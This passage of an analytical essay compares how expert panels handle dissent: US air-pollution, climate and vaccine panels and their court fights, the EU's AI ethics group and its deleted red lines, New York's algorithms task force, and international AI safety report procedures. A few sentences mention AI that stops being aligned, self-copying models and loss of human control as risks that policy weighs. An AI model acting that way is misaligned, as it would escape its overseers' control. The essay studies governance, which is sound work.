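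Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann doubt that any such test will work. *Are there limits to scientists' obligations to seek and engage dissenters?* (Intemann and de Melo-Martín, 2014) examines two older requirements, that dissenters respond to criticism and that they share some standards for judging theories, and concludes that both fail. The first could go wrong on a panel, where each side usually thinks the other has ignored its best argument. Their 2018 book, *The Fight against Doubt*, extends the criticism to tests based on inductive risk. *Who's Afraid of Dissent?* (de Melo-Martín and Intemann, 2014) had already called it "misguided and dangerous" to target dissent as an obstacle to policy. People who oppose a regulation often disagree about values, such as how much safety is worth paying for, so silencing scientific objections won't change their minds.

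Nash's *In defense of “targeting” some dissent about science* replies that leaving dissent alone can also be misguided and dangerous. The authorities may sometimes have good enough reason to think a dissent is harmful, even without a perfect test, and relying on education to correct the damage has its own risks.

Nash has a point about public campaigns, where people can often find out who paid for a study without first deciding whether it is right. For panels, de Melo-Martín and Intemann have the better argument. The people applying the test would usually be the majority or the sponsor, whom the dissent criticises. Dissent can also do less harm on a panel, because members were chosen for relevant knowledge and the majority can print one reply instead of answering the same objection for years. A word limit and a declaration of interests restrict what a paid dissenter can do, and they apply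 equally to a member who turns out to be right.

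## US panels dismissed, re-formed and challenged in court, 2018–2026

Rules about dissent protect a panel's members only while the panel exists. In 2018 and 2025, American officials dismissed an entire panel of experts. In 2025 the Department of Energy also passed over most climate scientists and had five critics of the mainstream view write its official report. Each time, other scientists published an independent rival assessment, but the effects varied widely.

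### The air-pollution panel that met without the EPA

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits fine-particle pollution (PM2.5) in the air. These particles are less than 2.5 micrometres across, small enough to get deep into the lungs. Every five years the EPA must review the limits with advice from the seven-member Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (CASAC). Seven people can't cover all the relevant science, so the EPA had long appointed a larger panel of specialists to help with each pollutant. The panel on particles started work in 2015.

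The EPA disbanded the panel in October 2018. It gave no explanation, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, though its acting head, Andrew Wheeler, said that CASAC would do the review itself. The law didn't require a larger panel. But Common Dreams (2019) reported that CASAC later acknowledged it lacked the expertise. The EPA then hired consultants, who had "significant industry connections", according to the American Thoracic Society's *EPA Issues Final Particulate Matter Standard* (2020).

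The former panel members first wrote to the committee they had been advising, making 44 recommendations in their *PMRP Letter to CASAC* (2018). The following March, 17 of the former members sent *Written Comments from 17 Members of the CASAC PM Review Panel* (2019). They wanted the EPA to withdraw two memos by its previous head, Scott Pruitt. One barred scientists who held EPA grants from the agency's advisory committees, and the other sped up the reviews. Federal courts threw out the grants rule in 2020.

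On 10 October 2019, a year after the EPA disbanded the panel, 20 of its members met again as the Independent Particulate Matter Review Panel. The Union of Concerned Scientists hosted them. Chris Frey, an environmental engineer and former chair of CASAC, led the meeting and kept as close as he could to official procedure. Frey later said the panel streamed the meeting live, took public comments and followed the EPA's ethics rules. The members weren't paid, according to the UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health, and they submitted their 183-page letter to the EPA as a public comment. They also made their case in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2020.

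The table compares their recommendations with what happened later, in micrograms per cubic metre.

| | Annual limit | 24-hour limit |
|---|---|---|
| In force in 2019 | 12 | 35 |
| Independent panel, 2019 | 8–10 | 25–30 |
| EPA decision, 2020 | 12 | 35 |
| New CASAC, majority, 2022 | 8–10 | 25–30 |
| New CASAC, minority, 2022 | 10–11 | 35 |
| EPA decision, 2024 | 9 | 35 |

The official committee couldn't agree in 2019 on whether to lower the limit for fine particles. Some members thought the evidence linking the particles to deaths was still too uncertain to justify a lower limit. Others cited studies that found harm where the air already met the limit, and studies that still found harm after excluding everyone exposed to more than 12 micrograms. In December 2020 Wheeler sided with the first group. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency*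 (2026), he noted that the average concentration across the main studies was 13.5 micrograms, above the existing limit.

This argument was weak because the average shows how polluted the air was in a typical study, not the level at which harm stops. If one study finds extra deaths at 8 micrograms and another finds them at 19, the average is 13.5, but the first study is still evidence of harm at 8. Wheeler had a better reason for caution, which is that it is generally hard to separate the effects of pollution from those of poverty or smoking, but the independent panel thought the studies had dealt with this well enough.

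Some of the independent panel's members had expected the EPA to ignore them and hoped that judges would listen, according to E&E News' *Panel touts tougher soot standards, hopes courts will help*. Several groups sued over the 2020 decision, but the new Biden administration asked the court to pause the case, and it was still paused more than five years later.

The 2020 election helped the panel much more than the courts did. Michael Regan, the new head of the EPA, dismissed all of CASAC's members in 2021 and appointed others. The new committee unanimously found the annual limit of 12 too high. In 2024 the EPA lowered it to 9, the middle of the range that the independent panel had recommended, but left the 24-hour limit unchanged.

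This confirmation is only partly independent, because the new committee's chair, Lianne Sheppard, had served on the dismissed panel, and Frey had joined the EPA as a senior science official. But the committee had studies that didn't exist in 2019, and even its minority wanted a limit below 12. EPA staff had also questioned the old limit while Wheeler was in charge. So the independent panel was probably right that 12 was too high, though the case for 9 instead of 10 or 11 depends partly on how large a margin of safety people want.

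Disbanding the panel was arguably suppression, because the EPA ended an official review before it could produce advice that the agency's leaders probably didn't want, and it offered no scientific reason. The EPA didn't block any findings, however, because the panel hadn't reached them yet, and its members could still publish.

### The fight over the 2024 limit

Industry groups and 25 states challenged the new limit, and in November 2025 the EPA, again under President Trump, joined them and asked the court to cancel its own rule. The opponents argued that the EPA could revise a limit ahead of schedule only after a "thorough review" of the science, whereas in 2024 it had only updated parts of its earlier assessment. They also argued that it should have considered costs.

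On 26 June 2026 the three judges unanimously rejected both arguments. They read the law as requiring a thorough review every five years and allowing narrower updates in between. They didn't decide whether 9 was the right number, since courts largely defer to the agency on that. They also noted that the states hadn't accused CASAC of improper motives.

In August, industry groups asked the Supreme Court to take the case, Chemnick (2026) reported in *Industry asks Supreme Court to scuttle Biden soot standards*. The states did the same in the Kentucky Attorney General's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*. In a supporting brief, *Amicus Brief*, Shapiro and Burrus call the EPA's choice of recent studies selective and argue that many places can't meet the limit because of wildfire smoke and dust. The second point may be a good reason to change how the EPA enforces the limit, but it doesn't show that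 the particles are harmless.

*PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling* (Jones, 2026) reports that the limit of 9 was still in force in mid-November. The EPA has yet to decide which areas exceed it, and a district court has ordered it to do so by 6 February 2027. Most states will not have to write plans to clean up their air until the EPA decides, more than seven years after the independent panel met.

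### The climate report by five critics

In 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, chose five scientists to review the evidence on climate change: John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer. All five had publicly disagreed with much of the mainstream view. Their roughly 150-page report, *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate*, came out in late July. The EPA cited it the same day in a proposal to repeal its 2009 "endangerment finding", the formal conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare.

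The authors accepted that greenhouse gases warm the planet. But they thought that many climate models predict too much warming, that most kinds of extreme weather in the United States show no long-term trend, and that drastic emissions cuts could do more harm than good. They also wrote that American policies would have an undetectably small direct effect on the global climate. That is true of most individual countries' policies over the next few years, but it doesn't mean that warming is harmless.

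The five defended their work by saying that official assessments had neglected some evidence, which they wanted to bring into the debate. They didn't claim to cover everything. Wright said he had no control over their conclusions, and the department invited public comments. The five also had relevant experience. Christy and Spencer run a well-known satellite temperature record, and Koonin had been an under secretary at the department under President Obama.

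More than 85 scientists replied on 2 September with a chapter-by-chapter review of over 400 pages, organised by Andrew Dessler of Texas A&M University and Robert Kopp of Rutgers University. They concluded that the report relied on selective quotation and weak statistics and wasn't fit to inform policy. Benjamin Santer, whose editing of the 1995 IPCC chapter had caused so much argument, said the report cited his research on the cooling of the upper atmosphere but contradicted his findings.

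Sea level is one example of the dispute. The five wrote that American tide gauges, taken together, showed no obvious acceleration. But tide gauges also record the land rising or sinking and the sea's natural swings over decades, which can hide an acceleration for a long time. Satellites, which cover almost the whole ocean, show that the rise has sped up since the 1990s. A reader who saw only the tide gauge data would be misled, even if every number was correct.

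The critics have the better case overall, but some of the report's points were mainstream. Climate scientists had already warned that several recent models project too much warming, and the IPCC has low confidence in trends for some kinds of extreme weather. The report could have been a useful minority report, of the kind Dang recommends, if the department had printed it beside the majority's reply. Instead, the department issued it alone, with the authority of an official assessment, and readers had to find the reply for themselves.

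The National Academies also reviewed the science, using their own money rather than waiting for an agency to commission a review. They reported in September that the evidence of harm from greenhouse gases had strengthened since 2009 and was beyond scientific dispute.

### A lawsuit that won the emails

The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued in August 2025 under the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), which requires balanced panels and open meetings. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Complaint* (2025) alleged that the department had hidden the group's existence for months and chosen only people who doubted mainstream climate science. Wright dissolved the group in early September, the day after the scientists published their review. The group's members said they would carry on independently.

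The government first argued that the group fell outside the act because it had only exchanged facts and information. Judge William Young rejected this argument on 17 September, as Bloomberg Law's *Climate Working Group Must Follow Advisory Law, Court Rules* (2025) reported. The government didn't seriously dispute the other violations and argued instead that dissolving the group had made the case moot. In December Young ordered the government to start handing over documents. The plaintiffs published the group's emails in January 2026. The House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Condemns Climate Working Group Sham* (2026) claimed the emails were full of ideological bias.

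On 30 January 2026 Young declared that the act had applied to the group. But according to the Climate Litigation Database, he was satisfied that releasing the records had repaired the harm from secrecy. He dismissed the EPA from the case because there was no persuasive evidence that it had broken the act, and he didn't order the department to withdraw the report.

Two weeks later the EPA repealed the endangerment finding anyway. It based the repeal on its reading of the Clean Air Act and no longer relied on the report. The scientists' review and the lawsuit may have persuaded the agency's lawyers that the report would be a liability in court. Or the lawyers may have preferred the legal argument from the start, because a future administration would find a repeal based on it harder to reverse.

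### The vaccine committee

On 9 June 2025, the day NIH staff sent the Bethesda Declaration, health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. removed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP). The committee has advised the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) since 1964 on who should get which vaccines. Its votes have unusual force for an advisory panel because most private health plans must cover a vaccine without charge once the CDC adopts the committee's recommendation.

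Kennedy called the old committee a "rubber stamp for industry profit-taking agendas" (Christensen, Howard and McPhillips, 2026, *US judge blocks Kennedy’s efforts to overhaul US vaccine policy*). He said that new members would restore public trust. His department said that without the removals, the administration couldn't have appointed a majority until 2028. Kennedy's complaint about industry was out of date, since Genevieve Kanter and colleagues found in *JAMA* that the share of members declaring a conflict of interest fell from about 43% in 2000 to about 5% in 2024.

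Kennedy named eight replacements two days later. Several had criticised vaccines or the government's response to COVID-19.

A week after their removal, the 17 former members wrote in *JAMA* that it had left the country's vaccine programme critically weakened. In July they wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that they had little faith in the new committee, and suggested that professional societies could work together on recommendations. Both articles were arguments about the process and didn't offer a new assessment of the vaccines.

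A separate team at the University of Minnesota, the foundation-funded Vaccine Integrity Project, reviewed more than 500 recent studies of vaccines against COVID-19, influenza and RSV (a common lung infection). The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical societies used the review in their recommendations. In August 2025 the academy advised COVID-19 vaccination for all children aged 6 to 23 months, although the CDC had stopped recommending it routinely for healthy children.

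The new committee had its own dissenters. In June 2025 Cody Meissner, a paediatrician whom Kennedy had appointed, cast the only vote against dropping flu vaccines that contain the preservative thimerosal. In December the committee voted 8 to 3 to stop recommending the hepatitis B vaccine for all newborns. Meissner voted no and said the change would do harm. Joseph Hibbeln, a psychiatrist, also voted no and objected that the committee had seen too little evidence. The committee met in public, so anyone could see how each member voted and hear why, unlike with most of the panels described so far. But the dissents didn't change the outcome. CDC scientists, who had some of the most relevant data, had no vote, and they couldn't present their own data at the meetings, according to Your Local Epidemiologist, in *A win for your access to vaccines, federal accountability, and health*.

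### Why the vaccine committee stopped meeting

The American Academy of Pediatrics and several other medical groups had sued in July 2025. They later expanded their case to challenge the new committee and the CDC's January 2026 decision to cut the number of vaccines recommended for all children, which the agency made without consulting any committee. On 16 March 2026 Judge Brian Murphy ruled for them on both. He blocked the January cuts, suspended 13 of the committee's 15 members and put all of its votes on hold. In his view, only six members seemed to have meaningful expertise in vaccines.

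The government appealed only the suspension of the 13 members. In its *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (2026), the Department of Justice complained that one judge had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system".

Robert Malone, a Kennedy appointee, also defends the removals. In *ACIP Goes Back to Court*, Malone and Malone point out that Regan dismissed the EPA's advisers in 2021 and that a court rejected a FACA lawsuit by some of them. The comparison is fair for the dismissals, but Regan took months to choose replacements and asked the public for nominations, whereas Kennedy replaced the committee in two days. A court could allow both dismissals and still find only one of the new committees unbalanced.

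The appeal judges seemed doubtful about Murphy's order at the 6 October hearing. Chief Judge David Barron said it was "hard to know precisely what harm this relief was designed to address", according to Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026). Judge William Kayatta asked whether the academy would still have a case if the suspended members came back and recommended exactly what it wanted, according to Malone and Malone's *The ACIP Case Gets Stranger*. The academy's lawyer said yes, because the committee would still be unbalanced.

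By mid-November 2026, the court hadn't ruled and the committee hadn't met since December 2025. According to Jaxen in *Health Officials Miss Childhood Vaccine Safety Report Deadline*, the CDC asked for nominations on 30 October, and the next meeting is due in February 2027.

The freeze also costs some patients money. In August 2026 the Food and Drug Administration approved a new type of flu vaccine for adults aged 50 and over. Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.’s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen* reports that private insurers don't have to pay for it without the committee's recommendation, and that some patients have paid for it themselves. For older vaccines, the insurance industry's trade group has promised that until the end of 2027 its members will keep covering everything the committee recommends.

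### What the excluded scientists needed

The three rival assessments drew mainly on published studies and needed no secret data. The air panel also had the drafts that the EPA's staff had released for comment. A dissenting scientist in the 1960s could not have challenged the Atomic Energy Commission's accident estimates this way, because the commission had not released its working papers.

| | Air panel, 2019 | Climate review, 2025 | Vaccine review, 2025 |
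|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 20 unpaid members | More than 85 volunteers | A university team |
| Money | Help from an advocacy group | Very little | A foundation's gift |
| Published in | EPA's public comments, then a journal | Energy department's public comments | A journal |
| Who used it | Hard to separate from later official advice | Opponents of the report | Medical societies |

Money and staff mattered most for the vaccine review because doctors need new advice on flu and COVID-19 vaccines every autumn, whereas a limit on air pollution can stay in place for years. Volunteers could answer the climate report in five weeks, but they would probably struggle to do that every year.

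Publication in a well-known journal made the scientists' arguments more visible but didn't give them any power. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the air panel's case six months before the EPA rejected it. The EPA adopted an annual limit within the panel's range only after an election changed the agency's leadership, and even then it kept the 24-hour limit at 35. The medical societies could have an effect while Kennedy was still in office because doctors already followed their advice, and some states changed their laws so that insurers or pharmacists could rely on it too.

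The lawsuits succeeded in some ways, but organisations brought them, not the scientists whom officials had dismissed or passed over. The plaintiffs in the climate case could show harm fairly easily, because FACA entitles the public to a panel's records and the department had withheld them. Plaintiffs find it harder to prove that the choice of members harmed anyone, as the vaccine appeal shows. Murphy's order went much further than Young's but didn't reinstate any of the 17 former members.

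## Members who spoke out against the first official AI reports, 2018–2019

Members of two early government panels on AI, in Brussels and New York, publicly attacked reports that carried their own names. The dismissed vaccine advisers, by contrast, criticised a committee they no longer belonged to. The Brussels members complained that colleagues had weakened the text, while the New York members said the city had given them too little information to write a good report. Both panels gave policy advice as well as assessing evidence, so later events can settle only some of the points their members argued about.

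### Four red lines

The European Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018 to write ethics guidelines for people who build or use AI, and then recommendations to governments on law and investment. *No red lines*, by Klöver and Fanta, reports that 23 of the 52 members came from companies such as Google, Nokia and Airbus. Members from lobbying associations brought industry's total to 26, half the group. Only four members were experts in ethics.

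Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, represented Europe's universities. The group asked him and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out whatever their benefits. The two held several workshops. Their red lines included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens as practised in China, automatic identification of people by face recognition, and AI systems that conceal that they are machines.

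The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence published the first public version, *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, on 18 December 2018. By then the four uses came under the milder heading of "critical concerns", and the group admitted that it hadn't agreed how far they were concerns at all. Most of the text was heavily qualified. For example, the group said that identifying people without their consent needed a clear basis in law or core values, but was sometimes desirable, as in detecting fraud. It supported the European Parliament's resolution on autonomous weapons but added that such weapons might reduce civilian casualties. The plainest prohibition, in an earlier section, was that citizens "should never be subject to systematic scoring by government".

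The final guidelines of 8 April 2019 still covered all four subjects. Legal Futures' *Ethical impacts from AI “unimaginable”, says EU think tank* led with the warnings about tracking, scoring and weapons. But the group had dropped the sentence about never scoring citizens and now accepted scoring that was clearly justified, proportionate and fair. The guidelines did not use the terms "red lines" or "non-negotiable".

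Metzinger said that the document no longer contained any non-negotiable principles. This is slightly too strong, because the guidelines describe some rights, such as human dignity, as absolute and advise against going ahead with a system when no acceptable trade-off exists. However, they don't name any use of AI that always fails this test, and red lines were meant to name such uses.

### Who took them out

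Metzinger blamed the industry members in general. Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC, told Klöver and Fanta that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the technology lobby Digitaleurope, had made sure that the term "red lines" was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. Pachl also thought the group's membership was unbalanced. The software company SAP had an employee in the group and the group's chairman on its supervisory board, and it also belonged to Digitaleurope. The group had no academic specialist in data protection.

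The account of who deleted the red lines comes from people who wanted to keep them. Their account is plausible, since companies had an interest in avoiding a list of forbidden products, but Bergmann, who had helped write the list, also worked for a company.

The closest thing to an official reply came from Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the group for the Commission but wrote in her own name. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) explains that the Commission wanted practical guidance, which required engineers and companies as well as philosophers. More than 500 people and organisations commented on the December draft, and they were as divided as the members. Some thought the draft's tone was too negative, and others thought it was too optimistic.

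Industry pressure doesn't explain the deletion of a passage on long-term risk so well. The December draft had named three developments that were probably very unlikely but could do great harm: conscious AI, AI that makes and acts on its own moral judgements, and general AI that improves itself without supervision. A footnote warned that self-improving AI might stop being aligned with human values even if its designers had carefully built them in. The group proposed spending money to reduce the uncertainty. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Haggstrom (2019) recalls working with Metzinger on text for the guidelines that was not kept.

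According to Klöver and Fanta, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to withdraw if the long-term concerns stayed in. Feynman had made a similar threat to get his appendix into the *Challenger* report. The final guidelines kept a few sentences recommending regular reassessment of long-term concerns, but moved the examples to a footnote, which adds that many people consider them unrealistic. This shows that the members disagreed, but not how many were on each side or why.

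That footnote looks worse in hindsight. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and its preamble mentions loss of human control and models that copy themselves or train other models. The EU now has a scientific panel that can warn regulators about such models. Metzinger had only asked for institutions to keep watching for his worst cases, and the EU has since decided to do so, though this doesn't show that those cases will happen.

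### The charge of ethics washing

Metzinger published his criticism in the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* as the guidelines came out. He calls the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" in the extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*. He also calls them the best in the world on the subject, though "a compromise of which I am not proud".

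He used "ethics washing" to mean organising ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace binding rules. The guidelines were voluntary, so he had some grounds for concern. The group had also stopped discussing its legal recommendations in November 2018 because it feared finishing the guidelines late. The tight deadline is enough to explain the pause, though the pause also suited companies that didn't want new laws.

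Later events count against the stronger charge, that ethics would replace regulation. In June 2019 the same group's second report, which Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl had shared responsibility for drafting, recommended a ban on mass scoring of individuals. The guidelines had avoided recommending one less than three months earlier. The Commission proposed a binding law in April 2021.

In Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, Metzinger and another member, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, complained that the European Commission had published its 2020 policy paper on AI without waiting for the group's final results. Members had to read about it in the press. The two concluded that the group's few ethicists had been a "fig leaf". The Commission maintains that the group's documents contributed to its approach to AI. Both accounts can be true, because officials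 may have used the published reports while ignoring the members who wrote them.

Metzinger's dissent was late and outside the official process, but nobody suppressed it. The group had published a draft that anyone could compare with the final text, and he was free to explain his objections. The guidelines carried only a general notice that the members supported the overall framework without necessarily agreeing with every statement. A reader who missed the newspaper article wouldn't have learned that Metzinger, who had helped write the red lines, objected to their removal.

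### What became law

Article 5 of the AI Act lists practices that the EU prohibits, and it has applied since February 2025. Other articles deal with some of the remaining red lines.

| Red line drafted in 2018 | Guidelines, 2019 | AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring of citizens | Acceptable if justified and proportionate | Article 5 bans harmful forms |
| Identification by face recognition | A critical concern | Article 5 bans some police use |
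| AI systems in disguise | People should know they are dealing with a machine | No general ban, but Article 50 requires disclosure |
| Research on autonomous weapons | A critical concern | Outside the Act |

The ban on scoring comes closest to the original red line. It covers companies as well as governments. It applies when a score based on people's behaviour or character leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment out of proportion to what they did. An ordinary credit score based on relevant financial data is still legal.

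The rule on face recognition is much narrower than the red line. The police may not use it to identify people in public places in real time, except for purposes such as finding abducted people, preventing an imminent terrorist attack or locating suspects in serious crimes. They may search recorded footage under certain conditions. Article 5 also bans companies and governments from building face databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras.

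A disguised AI system breaks Article 5 only if it manipulates or deceives people in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. Otherwise the law relies on disclosure, which is roughly what the 2018 draft proposed.

Weapons are the clear failure, since the Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes. In the Forschung & Lehre interview *Geist aus der Flasche* (2021), Metzinger called the omission a success for the arms lobby. It is at least as likely that weapons were left out because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. Metzinger said that some members of the group had wanted to leave the question to national governments. He also conceded that industry had one good argument against high standards in general, that research might move to countries with lower ones.

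The Act shows that legislators could write at least two of the red lines as enforceable bans, though narrower ones. It doesn't prove the red lines right, because they were value judgements. It also doesn't show that the bans came from Metzinger and Bergmann's list, since members of the European Parliament and many campaign groups were asking for similar bans.

### New York's missing list

The members in New York had a more basic problem, because the law that created their task force didn't require the city to disclose which algorithms it used. In August 2017 a city council member, James Vacca, proposed that agencies publish the source code of algorithms they used to target services, impose penalties or direct policing. City officials objected that this was impractical and would help people cheat the systems. A later draft would have required the mayor to publish a list of all the systems.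 The council dropped that requirement too, and in December it voted 47 to 0 for a version that only created a task force.

Local Law 49 of 2018 gave the task force 18 months to recommend procedures for six things, including deciding which automated decision systems needed oversight, explaining automated decisions to the people affected, checking whether a system disadvantaged people of a particular race, age or sex, and helping anyone it had harmed. The law defined these systems as computerised algorithms that make decisions or help to make them. Mayor Bill de Blasio appointed the members. Three city officials led the task force, and six of its 17 other members also worked for the city.

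Members from outside the government repeatedly asked which systems the city used. At a council hearing in April 2019, the chairman, Jeff Thamkittikasem, said that the city didn't plan to make a list for the task force or the public. Almost a year after the mayor appointed them, the members hadn't examined any city systems. Two of them, the computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich and the technology researcher Solon Barocas, testified at the same hearing. At a public forum later that month, other members candidly answered residents' questions about the dispute, and the chairs ended the session half an hour early.

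The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force published its report in November 2019, mainly proposing a central office to guide agencies. One chapter describes members' disagreements about the definition, the office's powers and how much detail to include, but identifies them only as "some members" and "other members". The task force admitted that reaching consensus had sometimes meant "adopting more generalized recommendations". By the end, the members had reviewed four systems, one each from the transport, police, education and fire departments.

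Meredith Whittaker, a member who had co-founded the AI Now Institute at New York University, publicly criticised the process and rejected the suggestion that the law's broad definition had been the obstacle. Albert Fox Cahn, a lawyer who had attended for one of the member organisations in 2018, wrote that the city's delays had turned into "outright denials", although the data existed. Nextgov quoted his article in *New York Just Set a ‘Dangerous Precedent’ on Algorithms, Experts Warn*.

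The city replied that Cahn had attended only three of several dozen meetings and events and had misunderstood the task force's legal mandate. Its spokeswoman, Laura Feyer, told MuckRock that the members had seen specific examples and that the report reflected an "overwhelming consensus" (*With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps*).

The city had a reasonable legal argument. The council had considered a compulsory list and removed it, and the law didn't oblige the city to release confidential information. Read literally, the definition also covered any spreadsheet with a formula that helped someone make a decision. But the city could have shown members a list without publishing it. The law allowed the chair to restrict attendance at meetings that dealt with confidential material, so the council had evidently expected some members to see such material. Listing only the most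 important systems would also have avoided most of the trouble with spreadsheets.

Withholding evidence harmed the New York task force more than deleting words harmed the group in Brussels. Metzinger knew which words the group had removed, and a signed statement in the guidelines could have restored them. A separate statement in New York could have recorded that the city refused to provide a list, but not what was on it. Task force members couldn't object to an unfair system they didn't know existed. The lack of examples may have made it easier to agree, since members are less likely to fight over a general principle than over a particular police program. They needed a right to obtain records, or at least to publish a list of refused requests, as British advisory committees may.

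### The shadow report

On 4 December 2019 the AI Now Institute published a shadow report, *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson 2019). Richardson edited the work of 26 other contributors from AI Now, civil rights groups and universities. None of them was an appointed member of the task force, although Cahn contributed and Whittaker endorsed the report. The contributors wrote it before the official report came out, so it doesn't respond to it. It is also an account by advocates, many of whom took part in the dispute.

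The shadow report was far more specific than the official one. Agencies would have 20 days to explain an automated decision, or five business days if it concerned something critical such as welfare benefits. If a system harmed people or discriminated, agencies would have to stop using it if staff could do the work without it, and otherwise redesign it with help from the people affected.

Some details of the shadow report were unsound. As an example of a standard, the contributors suggested that an agency shouldn't use a system that affected a protected group at a rate that "varies by four-fifths or more" unless it explained publicly why it needed the system and why no less discriminatory alternative would do. They presumably meant a familiar American test for hiring discrimination, which flags a group whose success rate is below four fifths of the highest group's rate. If an employer hires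 50% of male applicants and 35% of female ones, the ratio is 0.7 and the test flags it. Under a literal reading of the shadow report, the gap wouldn't count until the women's rate fell to 10%. An outside reviewer would probably have caught the mistake.

The contributors couldn't supply the missing evidence either. In April 2019 AI Now compiled its own chart of the city's systems from news reports and public documents, but it could include only systems that someone had already uncovered.

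### Whether the critics were right

The city soon showed that the members who had called a list feasible were right. De Blasio created the post of algorithms officer when the task force reported, and agencies began reporting their tools for 2020. A week after the official report, the council member Peter Koo introduced a bill requiring annual reports, and it became Local Law 35 of 2022. But the city was partly right that the original definition was too broad to work with. The 2022 law covers only tools that use machine learning or similar methods and materially affect the public, so most spreadsheets are presumably exempt.

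In February 2023 the New York state comptroller published an audit of how four New York City agencies managed AI. The auditors found that the city had no effective system for governing it. Agencies had to report some of their AI tools, but they had no common rules for using them and each had improvised. Officials from three of the four agencies, the police, education and children's services departments, had served on the task force.

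The audit supports the critics' complaint that the official report was too general to change much. Richardson had dismissed the new algorithms officer as an attempt to look active, and in early 2022 the city moved the officer's duties into a larger technology office. The auditors examined how agencies managed their systems, but they didn't establish that the systems the task force never saw had treated anyone unfairly.

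## How international and European AI panels handle disagreement, 2023–2026

New York's task force at least told readers that "some members" had disagreed with "other members". Three larger AI panels have started work since 2023, and they treat dissenters differently. For the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a summit in Britain, advisers nominated by governments could have a dissent noted, but the scientists who wrote the text could not. The United Nations (UN) panel of 40 experts has no published rule on dissent. The European Union (EU) scientific panel takes votes, and the most it can do is warn regulators about a particular AI model.

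### The chair decides

Governments backed the safety report at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, became its chair, and the British government supplied the staff. An interim edition came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

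The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the procedures. The chair appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers. Governments nominate a separate Expert Advisory Panel of about 30 people, who comment on drafts. Under paragraphs 16 and 17, the chair has ultimate responsibility for the report and makes the final decisions on its scope, writers and content, including the wording.

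Under paragraphs 31 to 33, when government nominees disagree, the chair and the staff first try to bring them to a consensus. If that fails, the chair decides the point. The nominees then receive a near-final version, and any who still disagree can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

The writers and senior advisers have no such option. They get "shared credit as contributors", so a specialist who loses an argument about her own chapter must accept the result, withdraw, or publish her objection elsewhere. At the National Academies, authors have the right to dissent, but here that right belongs to people whom governments chose to read the authors' work, some of whom are officials. The nominees for the interim edition, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), included university researchers, an official of the European Commission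 and another from a French government directorate. Readers would therefore have to guess whether a nominee's footnote expressed a scientist's doubts or a government's wishes.

A large advantage of this arrangement over the IPCC's approval sessions is that no government can delete a finding, because the chair can overrule its nominee and print the objection. The deletions that Robert Stavins described in Berlin would have required Bengio's consent here. Readers also know that the chair is responsible for the wording.

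But much then depends on Bengio, who is among the best-known scientists warning that AI could cause a catastrophe. A writer who thinks the danger is exaggerated has to convince him. Paragraph 8 provides a partial check by requiring the report to acknowledge where and why experts in the wider field disagree. The January 2025 edition did this for loss of control, meaning that people could no longer direct or stop an AI system. It reported that some experts thought this implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. That is far more open than the 1956 genetics panel was about its estimates, but it doesn't show how many experts held each view or which view the chapter's writers held.

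Paragraph 33 also doesn't specify how long a dissent may be, whether the nominee signs it, or whether it is in the nominee's own words. The interim edition appears to contain one such note, from an adviser who thought the language could make the outlook seem bleak whatever anyone did. That objection is hard to test, like Richard Tol's complaint about the IPCC's summary in 2014.

The procedures covered only the two versions of the first report, and the government intended to review them before any further edition, so as written they did not cover the nominees who advised on the 2026 edition. The United States took part in the earlier editions but is not among the nominating countries in that one. Its absence, like the four missing names on the WHO report about COVID-19, reveals little about the reason. The American government may have disliked the findings or lost interest in international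 reports of this kind, but either way it had no nominee who could write a dissenting footnote.

### A UN panel without rules for dissent

The UN's panel has a broader subject and a more formal basis. The General Assembly created it by consensus in August 2025 through the resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*. The panel is to review existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI and publish one report a year, which should be relevant to policy but not recommend any. It can also issue shorter "thematic briefs". Its mandate excludes military uses.

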